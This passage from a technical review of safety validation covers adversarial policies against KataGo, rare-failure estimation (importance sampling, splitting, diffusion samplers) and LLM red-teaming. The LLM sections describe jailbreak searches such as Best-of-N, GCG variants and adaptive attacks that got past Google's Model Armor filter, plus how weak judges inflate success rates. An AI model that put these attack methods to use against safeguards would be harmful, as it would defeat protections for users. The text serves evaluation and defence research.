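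The opponent trained only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It had score-based access to KataGo's neural network, which it used to predict KataGo's replies when planning its moves. Because an untrained opponent would lose nearly every game, training began with an older version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the opponent's win rate rose.

The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo to prevent the early pass and trained a new opponent, which led KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and captured the whole group. The new opponent won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. It won 95.7% when the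 patched KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a level well above the best human players. Even against an unpatched KataGo with 10 million visits, it won 72%.

Amateurs could beat the opponent, but it beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness. Other Go programs had the same weakness, and human experts learned to exploit it without a computer. KataGo was far stronger than any human player, but its self-play evidently had not reached an equilibrium, at which its strategy should have been unexploitable.

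Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, two of which trained KataGo against attacks. For one, KataGo's developers had already added positions from the ring attack to its training. For the other, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo through nine rounds, and in each round it learned to beat a new opponent before the next one began training. Both versions defended well against the attacks used in training, but new opponents still beat them.

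| Defence | New opponent | Visits per move by KataGo | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| More positions added, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final opponent from the same series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

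In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The opponent that plays this attack used 6% as much computation as KataGo's training, and the separately trained ring attack used less than 5%. The defences made the attacks harder at high search levels. Without them, the original ring attack won 97% of games at 4,096 visits.

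The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the sliding filters had caused the blind spot. The ring attack beat that version too, so the type of network is probably not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake. The nine rounds of training supplied such positions, but KataGo still failed when the size of the ring or the stones inside it changed in ways that people can easily handle.

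## Mapping failure regions and estimating how likely failure is

Each defence of KataGo removed some failures but left others for a new opponent to find. To judge what is left, a developer has to study the target's whole failure region, which is the set of all allowed inputs on which it fails:

F = {x in the allowed set : the target fails on x}

For a controller, x is a complete sequence of disturbances. A search that finds one failure shows only that F is not empty. It doesn't show where the boundary of F lies, how many separate parts F has, or how probable a failure is. Two failing inputs belong to the same part if a continuous path of failing inputs connects them. The probability of failure is

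p_fail = ∫ p(x) dx over all x in F

where p(x) is the density under the disturbance model. A region can fill a tenth of the allowed set and still have a probability of one in a billion, if every disturbance in it is extreme.

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, point out that finding a failure or estimating a failure rate doesn't show which states lead to failure. To map the boundary of the safe states, they look for the largest set of states such that a system starting in the set never leaves it. If the system can move only a limited distance in one step, it can leave only from a state near the edge, so the tests can concentrate there. In a square of 100 by 100 cells with moves of at most two cells, only 784 of the 10,000 cells are that close to the edge.

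### Why a search keeps finding the same failure

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, use a small example with two parts. The target has two inputs, each an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. It fails when x₂ is at least 3 and x₁ is either at least 3 or at most −3. The score is

3 − min(|x₁|, x₂)

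and the target fails when this reaches 0 or less.

Suppose a random search has found a failure at (3.1, 3.1). To reach the other part of the failure region by small changes, it would have to cross x₁ = 0, where the score is 3, as bad as at the origin. A search that keeps only improvements will never cross that line, however many queries it has, even if it restarts from the known failure. Restarting from random points helps because each start leads to the part on its own side. Ten random restarts would all end on the same side only 0.2% of the time. But if only one start in a thousand led to the second part, ten restarts would find it about 1% of the time.

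Each part has a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, for a total of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. (The paper lists 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, probably an exponent error.) An engineer who fixed the first part and repeated the search from the old failure might find no more failures, even though half of the original risk remained.

Searches for a single failure tend to converge on one kind of failure, according to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023). *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that they usually cover a limited portion of the failure space. Adaptive stress testing has the same tendency because it looks for the single most likely failure.

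### Searching for different failures

One remedy is to lower the searcher's reward on paths to failure it has already found. When the search by Beard and Baheri converges on one such path, it finds the step where the best action has the largest lead over the second best and lowers the reward for that step. Repeating this shrinks the lead until the searcher tries another action.

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, applies a different remedy to language models by keeping a grid of prompts, with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. A language model rewrites a prompt from the grid to fit a chosen cell, and a judge model compares the result with the prompt already there. Each cell keeps its own best prompt, so one very effective attack can't displace all the others. A grid of ten kinds of harm and ten styles can hold 100 different prompts.

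But people choose the rows and columns, so the grid has no cell for a kind of failure that fits none of them. The number of filled cells also doesn't measure how often users would send such prompts. Estimating that frequency requires a distribution of inputs and a way to sample from it.

### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest estimate draws n inputs from p(x), runs the target on each and counts the failures. Its relative standard error is

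√((1 − p_fail) / (n · p_fail))

which for rare failures is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. If the failure probability is one in a million, that means 100 million runs, or more than three years at one run per second.

To check their own method, Delecki and colleagues ran two billion plain simulations of a lunar lander that sometimes misses its landing pad. The runs took 520 days of sampling time. The estimated failure probability was 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, so the runs contained roughly 1,100 failures and the relative error was about 3%.

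### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change afterwards. Each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

estimate of p_fail = (1/n) · (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the samples that fail)

If the sampling distribution q makes an input a thousand times as likely as it really is, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is correct on average for any q that can produce every failing input, but the error in any one estimate depends heavily on q.

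For example, suppose the target has one input, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and fails when it exceeds 4.753. The probability of this is almost exactly one in a million. If q is a normal distribution centred on 4.753, also with a standard deviation of 1, about half of the samples fail. The weight of a sample at x is

p(x)/q(x) = exp(−4.753x + 4.753²/2)

A failure right at the threshold has a weight of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and one at x = 5 has a weight of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. The average of the squared weights over all the samples, counting safe ones as 0, is

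exp(4.753²) · P(Z > 9.506) ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻¹²

where Z is a standard normal variable. Dividing this by p_fail² and subtracting 1 gives 5.4, the relative variance of a single sample. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 5.4/0.1², or about 540 runs instead of 100 million.

The ideal sampling distribution q would be the input distribution p restricted to the failure region and rescaled. Every importance weight would then equal the failure probability p_fail, so one sample would give the exact answer. Constructing this q requires knowing p_fail, so practical methods only try to approximate the ideal q.

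### When the new distribution misses a part

Now suppose the target also fails below −4.753, which doubles the failure probability to two in a million. With the same q, the chance that a sample lands in this lower region is about 10⁻²¹. In practice, 540 runs will give an estimate near one in a million, half the true value. The error computed from the samples will still be about 10%, because none of them will have landed in the lower region.

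The method remains unbiased in theory. If a sample did land at −4.753, its weight would be about 5 × 10¹⁴ instead of a few millionths. The long-run average is correct only because it includes an event that will never happen in a real test. Drawing half the samples from a second normal distribution, centred on −4.753, solves the problem with no extra runs, but it requires knowing about the lower part.

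Controllers are also difficult because the best q depends on the current state. A gust to the left may matter only when the vehicle is already drifting left. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) chooses disturbances according to the state and compares this with methods that use the same distribution at every state. It measures errors against reference values from 10 million plain runs. These references are less accurate for rarer failures, where the methods are most needed. Their relative error is about 3% at a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and 32% at 10⁻⁶.

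### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds a suitable q in several rounds. It starts from p and works as follows.

1. It draws, for instance, 1,000 inputs from the current distribution and runs the target on each.
2. It sets a threshold at the score that the best 10% of the runs reach, or at actual failure if at least 10% of them fail.
3. It gives the runs past the threshold the weights p(x)/q(x), and fits a new distribution to them.
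4. It repeats these steps with the new distribution until the threshold reaches failure. The last distribution then serves for importance sampling.

In the example with one threshold, with the standard deviation fixed at 1, the successive thresholds are about 1.3, 3.0, 4.6 and finally 4.753. The centre of the distribution moves from 0 to 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and then 4.9. These steps take 4,000 runs, and the final estimate takes a few hundred more.

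The method needs a score that shows how close a safe run came to failure. It also assumes that some member of the chosen family of distributions fits the failure region. A single normal distribution with a fixed width does not fit when both ends of the range are dangerous. The two ends pull its centre in opposite directions, so the centre stays near 0 and the search makes no progress.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports this problem with the method, which it used as a baseline at a simulated road intersection. For a vehicle coming from the west, the method found hardly any failures in two areas where they were common. Its samples also matched the true failures less closely than a diffusion model's did (a density score of 0.64 versus 0.89).

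### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides one rare event into a series of common ones, and it doesn't need a family of distributions. In the normal example, with thresholds of 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75, an input has a 10% chance of exceeding each threshold once it has exceeded any earlier ones. Its chance of exceeding all six is therefore 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

1. The method draws n inputs from p and keeps the 10% that come closest to failure.
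2. It copies the survivors until there are n inputs again.
3. It makes small random changes to each copy. It rejects any change that falls back behind the threshold, and accepts the others at a rate that keeps the copies distributed according to p.
4. It sets the next threshold at the best 10% and repeats the process until the threshold reaches failure.
5. The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each threshold.

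If the samples at each level were independent, an estimate with 10% error would take about 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total. In practice, copies stay similar to their parents unless the method changes them many times, and each change needs another run. In 2019, Webb and colleagues used splitting on image classifiers to estimate what share of allowed changes to an image produce a wrong label.

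Splitting can lose part of the failure region early. If the inputs that lead to it score poorly at first, the first selection discards them all, and the small random changes at later levels can't recover them. Delecki and colleagues add that methods built on such changes work poorly when there are many disturbances.

### Choosing tests near the estimated boundary

If each run of the target takes a lot of time or computing power, a fast statistical model that predicts where the target fails can replace most of the runs. This model is also called a surrogate, but it differs from the surrogate classifiers used in transfer attacks. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process, which gives every untested input a predicted failure probability f̂ and a measure of uncertainty. Each round of the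 method runs three tests on the target.

1. An exploration test goes where the uncertainty is high.
2. A boundary test goes where f̂(1 − f̂) is high, with some allowance for uncertainty. This product is 0.25 at f̂ = 0.5, where the predicted boundary lies, and only 0.09 at f̂ = 0.9.
3. A failure test is a random draw from the predicted failure region, in proportion to p(x).

The first two tests favour inputs that are likely in operation, but this preference fades over time. After each round, the method refits the surrogate to all the results. At the end, it adds up the probability of the predicted failure region on a fine grid, without running the target again. The method needs only a pass-or-fail result from each run of the target, not a graded score.

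Moss and colleagues tested every combination of the three rules on a problem with two separate square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Each combination had 90 tests, and the table shows averages over five repetitions.

| Rules used | Share of tests that failed | Relative error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Failure region | 70.7% | 21.7% |
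| Exploration and boundary | 18.9% | 18.5% |
| Boundary and failure region | 43.6% | 24.8% |
| Exploration and failure region | 31.8% | 10.1% |
| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% |

The boundary rule on its own tends to exploit a single region. The rule that found the most failures gave an estimate that was off by more than a fifth, so finding many failures doesn't make an estimate accurate. Exploration alone was almost as accurate as the full method, and with five repetitions the difference may be chance. Here, the other two rules mainly helped by finding nearly seven times as many failures, which is useful to an engineer who wants to fix them.

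The method was applied to a real system, a neural network intended for an autonomous cargo aircraft that detects runways in camera images. A flight simulator generated the images from the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway, and a test counted as a failure if the network missed the runway. In 999 tests, the method found 571 failures, while plain sampling would have found about six. It estimated the failure probability at 0.58%, and the estimate settled after just over 400 tests.

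The true probability is unknown, so the stable estimate could still be wrong. It assumes that neighbouring inputs behave alike, so it would miss a small failure region between the tested points. Moss and colleagues stress that it also depends on how likely each angle and distance is in operation, and they assumed simple distributions for these. Their grid has 500 values per input, or 250,000 points for two inputs. With six inputs it would have more than 10¹⁶ points, so problems with more inputs would need another way to add up the probability.

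### Generative models that sample failures

Delecki and colleagues use a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, to produce disturbances. The model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. It can represent several separate groups of failures, which a single normal distribution can't.

1. The method runs the target on 10,000 disturbance sequences drawn from p and records the score of each.
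2. It trains the diffusion model to produce a sequence for any requested score.
3. It requests scores between the current threshold and failure, runs the target on the resulting sequences, and records the scores they really get.
4. It moves the threshold so that about half of the new sequences are past it. It then trains the model again on all recorded sequences beyond the previous threshold, and returns to step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

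For the lunar lander, which has 400 disturbance values per run, this took 100,000 runs instead of two billion. The largest test, of a system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, had 1,200 values. Delecki and colleagues report that their samples matched the true failures better than those from the cross-entropy method or adaptive stress testing.

A diffusion model can still miss more than half of the true failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) measured coverage, the share of true failures that have a generated failure close by. For vehicles coming from four directions at an intersection, coverage was 0.90, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.43. Calculating coverage requires a collection of true failures from plain sampling, so nobody can measure it where failures are too rare to collect.

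Such samples show what failures look like, but they don't directly give the probability of failure. Reweighting them would require the density the model assigns to each sample, which a diffusion model doesn't produce as it generates the sample.

### Rare responses from a language model

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own probability of failure rather than lying inside or outside a failure region. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five safety-trained models. The table shows how many requests got at least one harmful response.

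| Model | One response, always taking the likeliest token | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures are sensitive to errors by the judge model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, those errors alone would make 63% of requests appear to fail. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge usually makes fewer errors than that, though its error rate could differ between models.

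Angell and colleagues avoid sampling 10,000 responses per request by using importance sampling, with an unsafe version of the target as q. They create this version by activation steering, which makes refusals less likely by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activations. This requires white-box access.

The weight of a response is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the unsafe version made every token 10% more likely, the weight would shift by a factor of about 190 million over 200 tokens. Angell and colleagues therefore let the unsafe version write only the beginning of the response. The original target writes the rest, so every further ratio is 1. They also mix in some of the target's own probabilities at each token.

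The cross-entropy method chooses how strongly to steer, when to switch and how much to mix. It samples responses with random settings, weights the harmful ones by how likely they are under the target, and picks the settings that make these weighted responses most probable. Angell and colleagues chose the settings using a tenth of the requests and reused them for the rest.

With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues also claim to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from only 500 samples, but plain sampling is a weak check at that level, because 10,000 samples contain one harmful response on average. They also excluded requests for which plain sampling found no harmful responses, which distorts the comparison further. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of being included, and its plain estimate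 is then at least ten times too high.

Rewording a request often changed its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. Grok-3, another language model, wrote 25 harmless-looking variants of each request. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the worst variant. The lower estimate is unreliable, because estimates also come out far too low when q misses the responses that carry most of the probability. But plain sampling of responses to the worst variants produced harmful ones sooner, so the ranking of variants seems to hold.

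### Forecasting from the ten worst prompts

A deployed model may receive billions of prompts, far more than a developer can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small sample of prompts to predict how bad the worst of many future prompts will be.

1. They draw between 100 and 1,000 prompts from the same source as the future ones.
2. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the target produces the unwanted output.
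3. They convert each p to −log(−log p) and keep the ten highest values.
4. They fit a straight line between these values and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
5. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they extend the line to a share of 1/n.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail gives a straight line on this scale.

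Along the line, the size of the probability's exponent shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, a factor of 1.2, so the next two values are 5/1.2 = 4.17 and 4.17/1.2 = 3.47. The forecast probability is 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 100,000.

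The main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. The unwanted output was usually one fixed sentence or a keyword in it, because its probability can be computed in a single pass through the model. The table compares the method with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the converted values. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

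| What they forecast | Line through the ten highest | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one unwanted output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Low forecasts matter because they make a model look safer than it is. Raising the sample from 100 prompts to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

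The last row of the table can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous. If the prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one response, the chance of at least one unwanted output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A million prompts with a probability of one in a million each give 63%.

Jones and colleagues also used a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled responses and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in them. Their forecasts of when the worst prompt would exceed a probability of one half were correct 75% of the time. Another test used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model's role, with multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no prompt in the sample had reached one half, the forecasts' average error for the worst future prompt was 0.14 on the probability scale, compared with 0.18 for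 the baseline.

The forecasts can also help a tester with a fixed budget choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from a better one. Choosing by forecast was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

The line only extends the trend in the ten worst prompts. If one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that works half the time, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing it, and without it the forecast for a million prompts could be far too low. Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the sample, which won't hold if attackers adapt to the model.

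Angell and colleagues later estimated the probability of any harmful response, rather than of one fixed sentence, and report accurate predictions for unseen prompts. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, using 30% to make the prediction and 70% to check it. This test was easier than it sounds because each request had 25 versions, so nearly every prompt in the second group had other versions of the same request in the first. The second group was also only 2.3 times as large as the first.

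## What a found failure shows, and what an unsuccessful search shows

All of these estimates depend on a judge or a simulator to determine which runs count as failures. If the judge or simulator misclassifies runs, a search can report false failures or miss real ones. A search can also find no failures because it was too weak.

### When the judge is wrong

Real failures are often rare among the inputs a search tries, so even an accurate judge often produces mostly false reports. Suppose a search tries 10,000 candidates, of which 10 are real failures. The judge recognises all 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. Only 10 of its roughly 110 reports, or about 9%, are real, even though it judged 99% of the candidates correctly.

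The judge's precision is the share of its reports that are real failures, and its recall is the share of real failures that it reports. Precision depends on how common failures are. With 1,000 real failures among the 10,000 candidates, the same judge would have a precision of 92%.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses to harmful requests. One judge was a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, trained for this task. The other three were small general-purpose language models given a short instruction to grade each response. The people judged about 45% of the responses harmful. The table's last column, calculated from the other two, shows the share that each judge would have called harmful.

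| Judge | Precision | Recall | Responses called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The same attack could therefore have a reported success rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. Gao did not tune the instructions, so better wording might raise the language models' recall.

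Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. For the classifier, this changes 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-7B, the result is 8%, which is too low because that judge's main error is missing harmful responses. Dividing by recall as well would correct for this, but only if both precision and recall stay the same on the new data. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. At that rate, it would produce about 1,600 false reports in the example with 10 real failures, so its precision would be 0.6%.

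### Searches that find the judge's mistakes

A searcher that needs a judge's approval will use the judge's mistakes as readily as the target's. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human ratings of 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The responses came from five attacks on four open models. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper gives the harmful group 78%, apparently by mistake, since its counts and its description of the ratings fit 22%.)

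The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Their average accuracy was between 50% and 60%, little better than chance. This test is harder than ordinary use because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. Even so, the gap is large, with the HarmBench classifier agreeing with people on 90% of Gao's responses but on only 45% for one combination of attack and target here.

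One of the five attacks, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and picks the response that a judge rates most harmful. With that many attempts, even a judge that rarely mistakes harmless responses for harmful ones can make the attack appear to succeed on nearly every request. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate and the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

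Another of the attacks, a variant of GCG, uses a judge's ratings to guide its search. On one target, a different judge ranked a harmful response from this variant above a harmless one only 48% of the time, compared with 64% for ordinary GCG. The human ratings did not consistently rise as the attacks went on, so the searches may have improved the score without making the responses more harmful.

A searcher can exploit other kinds of score too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained a searcher to make a defended model write a particular string. The searcher learned to repeat the string many times in its prompt. This raised the probability that the model would echo it but showed little about the defence.

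A second judge helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the example with 110 reports, a second judge that also recognises every real failure and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would leave 10 real reports and about one false report. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. When Schwinn and colleagues looked only at responses that three judges had got wrong, one held-out judge was right 17% of the time. A second judge that repeated 83% of the first one's mistakes would leave 83 false reports, and only 11% of the remaining reports would be real.

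Collecting several flagged responses for the same request also helps. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right and the flags are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten flagged responses is a real failure. Flags for the same request probably aren't fully independent, so the true figure is likely lower.

The most reliable remedy is for people to read the reported failures, as Nasr and colleagues did for all their attacks. This takes less work than it seems, because in the example people would read 110 responses instead of 10,000, but it can't recover failures the judge missed.

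### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A correctly judged failure is still of little use if the input could never occur. The log-probability term in adaptive stress testing and the rule checks in GPT-Red's training are meant to exclude such inputs. A faulty simulator is harder to guard against, because it can produce a crash from an ordinary input.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two results of the gap between simulation and reality. A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not happen in reality, and false confidence comes from a simulator that fails to expose a real failure. The researchers reviewed 235 studies of this gap, of which only 61 used more than one kind of measure, such as sensor signals and the car's behaviour. Even those measures don't show which discrepancies change a test's result.

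The easiest check is to run the same scenario again, because timing differences and bugs can make a simulator give different results for identical inputs. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found such inconsistencies in 1% to 5% of its tests, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator were potentially inconsistent.

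A search over thousands of scenarios will pick up many that fail by chance. A scenario that fails by chance in 5% of runs has only about a 3 in 10 million chance of failing all five of five replays. A failure that recurs in only some replays can still be real, because conditions on real roads also vary from moment to moment. In that case, the replays give a rough estimate of how often the failure happens.

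Replaying a failure in the same simulator can't detect an error that the simulator makes every time, but running it in a second simulator may. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for roads on which lane-keeping systems leave their lane. On one 70-metre road with three bends, a system drove off in two simulators but stayed in its lane in a third. They counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all three. When the search used a single simulator, 47% of the failures it found were valid. Their method, which runs every road in two simulators during the search and favours roads on which both give similarly bad results, raised this to 70%. Combining two separate searches afterwards gave 65%. But simulators can share a mistake, so a failure that occurs in all three could still be a false alarm.

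Only a physical test can settle whether a failure found in simulation also happens in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detailed copy of a Californian test track in a simulator. They simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on, and varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they waited. They then repeated selected cases on the track with a real car and a dummy. Of the track runs based on unsafe simulations, 5 of 8 (62.5%) were also unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy. Of those based on safe simulations, 93.3% were safe.

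With only eight runs, the true share of unsafe cases that carry over could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%. Some false confidence also remained, since 6.7% of the supposedly safe runs were unsafe.

Tests can also mix real and simulated parts. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared pure simulation, two mixed set-ups and fully real driving in matching scenarios, and found that a mixed-reality set-up reproduced the real failures best. Differences in the car's perception mattered more than differences in its movement. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) tested a small model car and found some failures that occurred only in the physical world. It suggests choosing physical tests from scenarios that the car passed in simulation, starting with those where its network's uncertainty was highest.

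The problem remains even with more realistic simulators. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that engineers from several companies said that reflections, materials and lighting are still difficult or costly to reproduce, and that a simulator can be good enough for one purpose but not for another.

### Do real attackers search this way?

Some critics accept that the failures are real but doubt that anyone would exploit them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argue that few attackers need to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers in practice use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against sophisticated searches.

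The evidence from deployed systems is mixed. Graham-Cumming's spam experiments support the critics, since he found many useful words on the web without the 10,000 messages his search with feedback took. But SimBA fooled Google Cloud Vision on most images for less than $10 each, which a motivated attacker could afford.

The objection about thousands of queries is weaker for language models. Nasr and colleagues tested Google's commercial filter Model Armor with Gemini 2.5 Pro behind it. Their search got past both in 90% of the scenarios, with a median of 22 queries per successful attack. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red successfully attacked the live office vending machine. Neither attack had to stay close to an original text.

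The defenders' case does not depend on what attackers do today, since an attacker whose simple methods stop working can move on to a search. Nasr and colleagues follow cryptography in assuming that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day isn't secure in the way that a good cipher is.

Researchers and critics also disagree about what a small perturbation budget is for. Researchers use it mainly because it keeps the correct answer the same, so any change in the model's label is clearly an error. A failure found within a small allowed set is also a failure within any larger set that contains it, including the set a real attacker would use. But a model that resists every tiny change may still fail on a blurred logo or a sticker, so the critics have the stronger case when such tests are used to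 show that a product is safe.

When a search tests a controller against wind or traffic, there is usually no attacker, so the worst case matters only in proportion to its probability.

### When the searcher is too weak

An unsuccessful search shows that one searcher, with one budget, found nothing. The target may be robust, or it may only have blocked the information that this searcher uses.

Suppose the four-input target from the worked example first rounds each input to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to an input of 0.5 now has no effect, so every entry of the gradient is 0 and the fast gradient sign method gives no direction for the change. But the target is as easy to fool as before. Random search with steps of 0.1 gets the same scores as without the rounding and still succeeds on its fourth query.

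In gradient masking, the failures are still there, but the gradient is zero or points the wrong way, which can mislead a search that follows it. Defences that distort class scores can similarly mislead searches that rely on those scores.

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the effect on a network for handwritten digits. Its developers had trained it to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, but the test limited the ℓ2 distance instead. The table shows the accuracy left after each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The last four attacks used only class scores, with up to 10,000 queries per image.

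| Attack | ℓ2 budget 2.0 | ℓ2 budget 2.5 | ℓ2 budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.5, PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%, using full access to the network and 100 starts. The Square Attack reduced it to 2.4% with a single run. A developer who tested only with PGD would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by a factor of 15.

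The PGD figures were still falling steeply between 10 and 100 starts, so there was no reason to think that 36.0% was the limit. It is also suspicious when an attack with less access does better than one with full access, because an attacker with full access can always ignore the extra information.

SignHunter failed for a different reason. It changes every pixel by the same amount, and with 784 pixels, a total budget of 2.5 allows a change of only 0.09 to each. The network had been trained to resist changes more than three times as large. SignHunter therefore searched only a part of the allowed set that contained few inputs that would fool the network.

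Because different searches fail for different reasons, Croce and Hein combined four of them in AutoAttack (2020). It contains two versions of PGD that set their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported.

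AutoAttack needs no tuning, so researchers can't weaken a test by choosing poor settings. But it is a fixed set of four attacks, and a new defence can block them all without being robust, so a convincing test also needs an adaptive attack.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. These papers had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks, or against general-purpose searches not adapted to the defence.

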